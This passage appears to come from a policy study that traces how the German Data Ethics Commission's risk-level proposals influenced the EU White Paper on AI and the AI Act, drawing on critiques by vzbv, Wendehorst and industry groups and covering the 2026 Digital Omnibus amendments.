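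The strategy's chapter on regulation repeats several points from the response, such as the calls for common principles and for flexibility in a crisis, but omits the call for more than two risk levels. The government may still have supported that idea, since the strategy dealt mainly with research, skills and funding, and its regulatory chapter is only about three pages long.

The last of the four papers is a reply of 9 March 2021 to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's federal states. In it, the Bundesregierung (2021) repeated almost word for word its earlier sentence about including experts' proposals, but this time it named the ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group and the recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission. It wrote that these contained ideas that could be taken up "where appropriate". The "further experts" in the response to the White Paper therefore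 probably included the Data Ethics Commission, although the government may have added the names only later.

The German government did acknowledge one concrete effect of the Opinion in this reply. It had commissioned a feasibility study on the supervision of algorithms in April 2020, on the basis of the Data Ethics Commission's recommendations. The government did not mention the number of risk levels, although it expected the European Commission to publish its draft law only six weeks later.

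## How participants and observers judged the influence

### The consumer federation's marks

On 29 April 2020, ten weeks after the White Paper, the consumer federation vzbv assessed how far politicians had followed the Data Ethics Commission's advice. In its *Evaluierung* (2020), vzbv gave the German government and the European Commission a joint mark on each of ten topics from the Opinion, using a five-point scale: not, hardly, partly, largely or fully implemented. It marked two topics "partly", five "hardly" and three "not" implemented.

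vzbv rated the risk-based approach with its five levels "hardly" and gave three reasons, all about the White Paper. It objected to the binary scheme and to the limit to certain sectors, and repeated both objections in June. Its example of a risky use outside those sectors was a personality analysis of someone's social media posts that helps decide whether they may use an online marketplace. Its third reason was that the White Paper's idea of harm was too narrow, because it left out economic damage and effects on society and on social groups.

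The criticism about harm is only partly right. The White Paper's test for risky uses covers economic harm, since it includes significant material damage, but it does not include harm to society as a whole.

Among the duties for algorithmic systems, documentation was rated highest, at "partly", because the White Paper would require records of training data and methods. The duties to publish a risk assessment and to give individual explanations of decisions were both rated "not".

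vzbv had an interest in the outcome. Its head had sat on the Data Ethics Commission, so the federation was marking others against advice it had helped to write. It also suspected that business was putting strong pressure on both governments, but offered no evidence. The marks came early, when the White Paper was still out for consultation. They also measure agreement rather than influence.

### What the co-chair proposed instead

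Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, had co-chaired the Data Ethics Commission with the ethicist Christiane Woopen. In June 2020 she wrote the part on private uses of AI for Schneider, Clément and colleagues' *Response to the public consultation on the White Paper*. She supported the European Commission's aims but doubted that the sector test would achieve them.

She based her argument on a distinction between physical and social risks. Physical risks are death, injury and property damage from unsafe products. Social risks include discrimination, manipulation, exploitation and total surveillance, and arise when people use AI to make inappropriate decisions. Physical risks are a traditional type, since it makes no difference to the victim of a car accident whether AI or another component failed. Wendehorst therefore wanted the EU to address them by updating its existing product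 safety and liability laws.

She considered social risks much more specific to AI than physical risks, and thought they justified new duties such as explaining decisions and using inclusive training data. But the White Paper's main examples of high-risk sectors were healthcare, transport and energy, where physical risks are prominent. The new duties would therefore apply to a self-driving car, which above all needs to be safe, but not to an online shop that sets personalised prices.

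Wendehorst acknowledged that the division is less clear in practice. Software that advises doctors can injure a patient and also change the relationship between doctor and patient, so it might need both sets of rules. Her criticism also applies better to the private sectors listed in the White Paper than to the scheme as a whole, which also listed parts of the public sector and made an exception for recruitment.

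She suggested a combination of three elements:

- horizontal principles to guide the interpretation of all the rules, for which she cited both the High-Level Expert Group's seven requirements and the Opinion's nine general standards
- a blacklist of practices such as manipulation, total surveillance and the exploitation of vulnerabilities
- detailed duties for high-risk applications only, such as recruitment, credit scoring, personalised pricing and the allocation of places in education

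The blacklist follows EU consumer law, which prohibits certain unfair contract terms and commercial practices and has a general clause covering similar cases. Anything not prohibited is allowed. Wendehorst thought this approach could suit small companies better than long lists of documentation duties, though she admitted that banned practices are hard to define, especially for discrimination and manipulation.

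The co-chair recommended identifying high-risk applications with criteria like those in the Opinion. But she wrote that it was "not decisive" whether the law used several risk levels, as the Opinion did, or a more flexible method, as long as the duties were proportionate to the risk. She considered the sector test a more serious departure from the Opinion than the number of levels, which vzbv and the German government had made a main point of criticism. She also named the Medical Device Regulation as an EU law that already used risk levels, which shows that the Opinion was not the only available model.

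### The objections from industry

Opponents considered from the start that the Opinion might have influence. On the day the Data Ethics Commission presented it, Chivot objected in *German Recommendations for AI Regulation Will Have a Chilling Effect*, a statement for the Center for Data Innovation, that companies already had to cope with the GDPR. Chivot argued that another layer of rules would discourage them from using AI, particularly if the rules covered the whole economy rather than single industries. If the Opinion inspired the coming EU law, Chivot warned, the result would be a "blueprint" for failing in the digital economy. The statement does not estimate the costs.

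Bitkom argued in more detail that risk assessments cost small companies relatively more than large ones and become redundant once a procedure is well established. It also wanted any judgement of an algorithm to include a comparison with the same decision made without one, because people make mistakes and discriminate too, and software can reveal existing discrimination. This is a serious point, because a test that considers only a system's own potential for harm could impose strict duties on software that makes fewer errors than the staff it replaces.

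In its June 2020 comments on the White Paper, the industry association Bitkom again saw no need for a law specifically on AI and called many of the proposed requirements very costly. It was more favourable to the cumulative criteria, the feature that vzbv and Wendehorst most wanted to remove, and said they "could be a reasonable way" to identify high-risk systems. It argued that a sector test alone would cover too much, while examining individual uses across all sectors would be complex and bureaucratic. It added that the EU should drop the sector test if nobody could define a high-risk sector clearly.

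vzbv's answer to business was that control creates trust. Outsiders cannot tell whether an algorithmic system obeys the law or discriminates, so their distrust is justified, and transparency and supervision would make consumers more willing to accept the technology. Bitkom rejected a similar claim in the White Paper for lack of empirical evidence. It suggested that legal uncertainty over the GDPR and missing standards might also explain why only 6 percent of German companies with more than 20 employees used AI. That figure shows how few companies used AI, but not why, and vzbv cited no data for its own explanation either.

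Wendehorst's reply to the consultation dealt with the comparison between people and machines, though it did not address Bitkom. She agreed that human discrimination is as old as mankind, but argued that flawed code looks neutral, is hard to explain, and can spread as developers copy it and build on it. She also pointed out that authorities can analyse and correct a machine's decision procedure without the human rights problems of controlling a person in the same way. On this view, supervision can be worthwhile even where software performs better than people on average.

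### The AI Act's risk levels

The European Commission replaced the two tiers with a more detailed scheme when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Irina Orssich, a European Commission official who worked on the law, summarises the adopted version in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, edited by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025). The Act bans a small number of uses, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. High-risk systems, such as medical devices and recruitment software, must meet requirements on data, transparency and cybersecurity and go through certification. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to transparency duties so that people know they are dealing with AI. The Act imposes no new obligations on other systems, which are the vast majority. During the negotiations, the legislators added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, with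 stricter duties for the most capable ones.

Two of these groups, the banned uses and the systems with only light duties, are missing from the White Paper but resemble the Opinion's Levels 5 and 2.

In her 2021 slides, *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, Wendehorst compared the proposal with the Opinion. She concluded that the European Commission had taken many of the Data Ethics Commission's points into account. Her examples were the structure of the regulation, the broad notion of AI, the risk-based approach and the role of sectoral and data protection authorities. But she warned that a similar pyramid in similar colours should not distract from "very important differences".

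| Point | Opinion | AI Act as proposed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning risk | One test for all systems, with sectoral laws to add detail | Lists drawn up by the legislator, partly by sector |
| Checks | Licensing and continuous audits for the more critical systems | Mostly internal; outside bodies for some biometric systems and where product law already requires them |
| Consumers and society | Harm to both counts | Little focus on either |
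| Explanations | For the people affected, in certain areas | For the business that uses the system |
| Enforcement by private parties | Rights of action for competitors and consumer organisations | None |

She also found the bans too narrow. The ban on manipulation applied only to physical or psychological harm, which left out economic decisions and voting. The ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities, and she asked whether it should also cover powerful "gatekeeper" services. In her view, the proposal heavily regulated real-time biometric identification rather than really prohibiting it.

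Some of these gaps later narrowed. García Majado, in the volume edited by Raue and colleagues, notes that the adopted bans are often broader than the proposed ones. The final Act also requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights, and Article 86 gives people a right to have certain decisions explained.

As a former co-chair, Wendehorst had some reason to see her group's work in the proposal. Her evidence that officials took it into account is the similarity of the texts. Her list of differences is more credible because it goes against that interest. The proposal was also published fourteen months after the White Paper, so her comparison provides little evidence of what the Opinion had achieved by February 2020.

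### Where the pyramid came from

*Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from a university research group on AI regulation, comes closest to tracing the risk levels to Germany. It describes a four-colour pyramid that European Commission officials showed at workshops from 2021, and calls its logic closely aligned with the Data Ethics Commission's proposal. The one difference, according to the guide, is that the German pyramid shows only how critical systems are, while the European one also shows that most are harmless. This difference is doubtful, because the Data Ethics Commission also put harmless applications at the broad base, and even Bitkom took the large green area to be the drawing's core message. The two pyramids are therefore even more alike than the guide suggests, although this does not prove that one was copied from the other.

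Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), found that much of the draft Act's wording came from a 2008 EU decision on product safety. Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), explains the risk-based approach by the principle of proportionality, as the White Paper had done. He gives product-safety law, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act as earlier examples of EU rules that depend on risk. The first two predate the Opinion, but the Digital Services Act dates from 2022 and so cannot have been a model for the White Paper.

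The Norwegian law professor Mahler (2022) offers a further explanation in *Between risk management and proportionality*. The proposed Act defined AI so broadly that uniform duties would have burdened many harmless systems, and in his view the risk levels served mainly to prevent this. The same reasoning applies to the Opinion, which covered an even broader group of systems. Two bodies that start from such broad definitions could independently arrive at a pyramid with a large unregulated base.

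Mahler and Gil Gasiola also doubt that the pyramid describes the law well. In his chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, Mahler treats it largely as a narrative device that only partly reflects the Act's structure. Gil Gasiola points out that the transparency duties do not form a separate risk level, because they apply alongside the other rules. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, could be high-risk and also have to identify itself as a machine. If they are right, and the European Commission did borrow the pyramid, that would show that the Opinion influenced how it presented the law more than how it wrote the rules.

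Ideas could also have passed between the two commissions through people who worked with both. The Data Ethics Commission's members included Paul Nemitz, a principal adviser in the European Commission's justice department. Woopen, the other co-chair, also chaired the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. Both could have told officials about the five levels before October 2019, but they could equally have brought EU thinking to the Data Ethics Commission. Nemitz did not work in the digital technology department, where Orssich coordinated AI policy. These dual roles connected the two commissions, but they do not show that the connection changed the White Paper.

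### The AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with different starting dates for its duties. In 2026 the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation meant to simplify how the rules take effect. The EU published it on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and it entered into force three days later (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026).

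The Omnibus extended the Act's bans, which since 2 December 2026 have also covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

At the same time, the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly to give its standards bodies time to specify how companies can comply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Recruitment software, for example, does not have to meet the requirements for another year.
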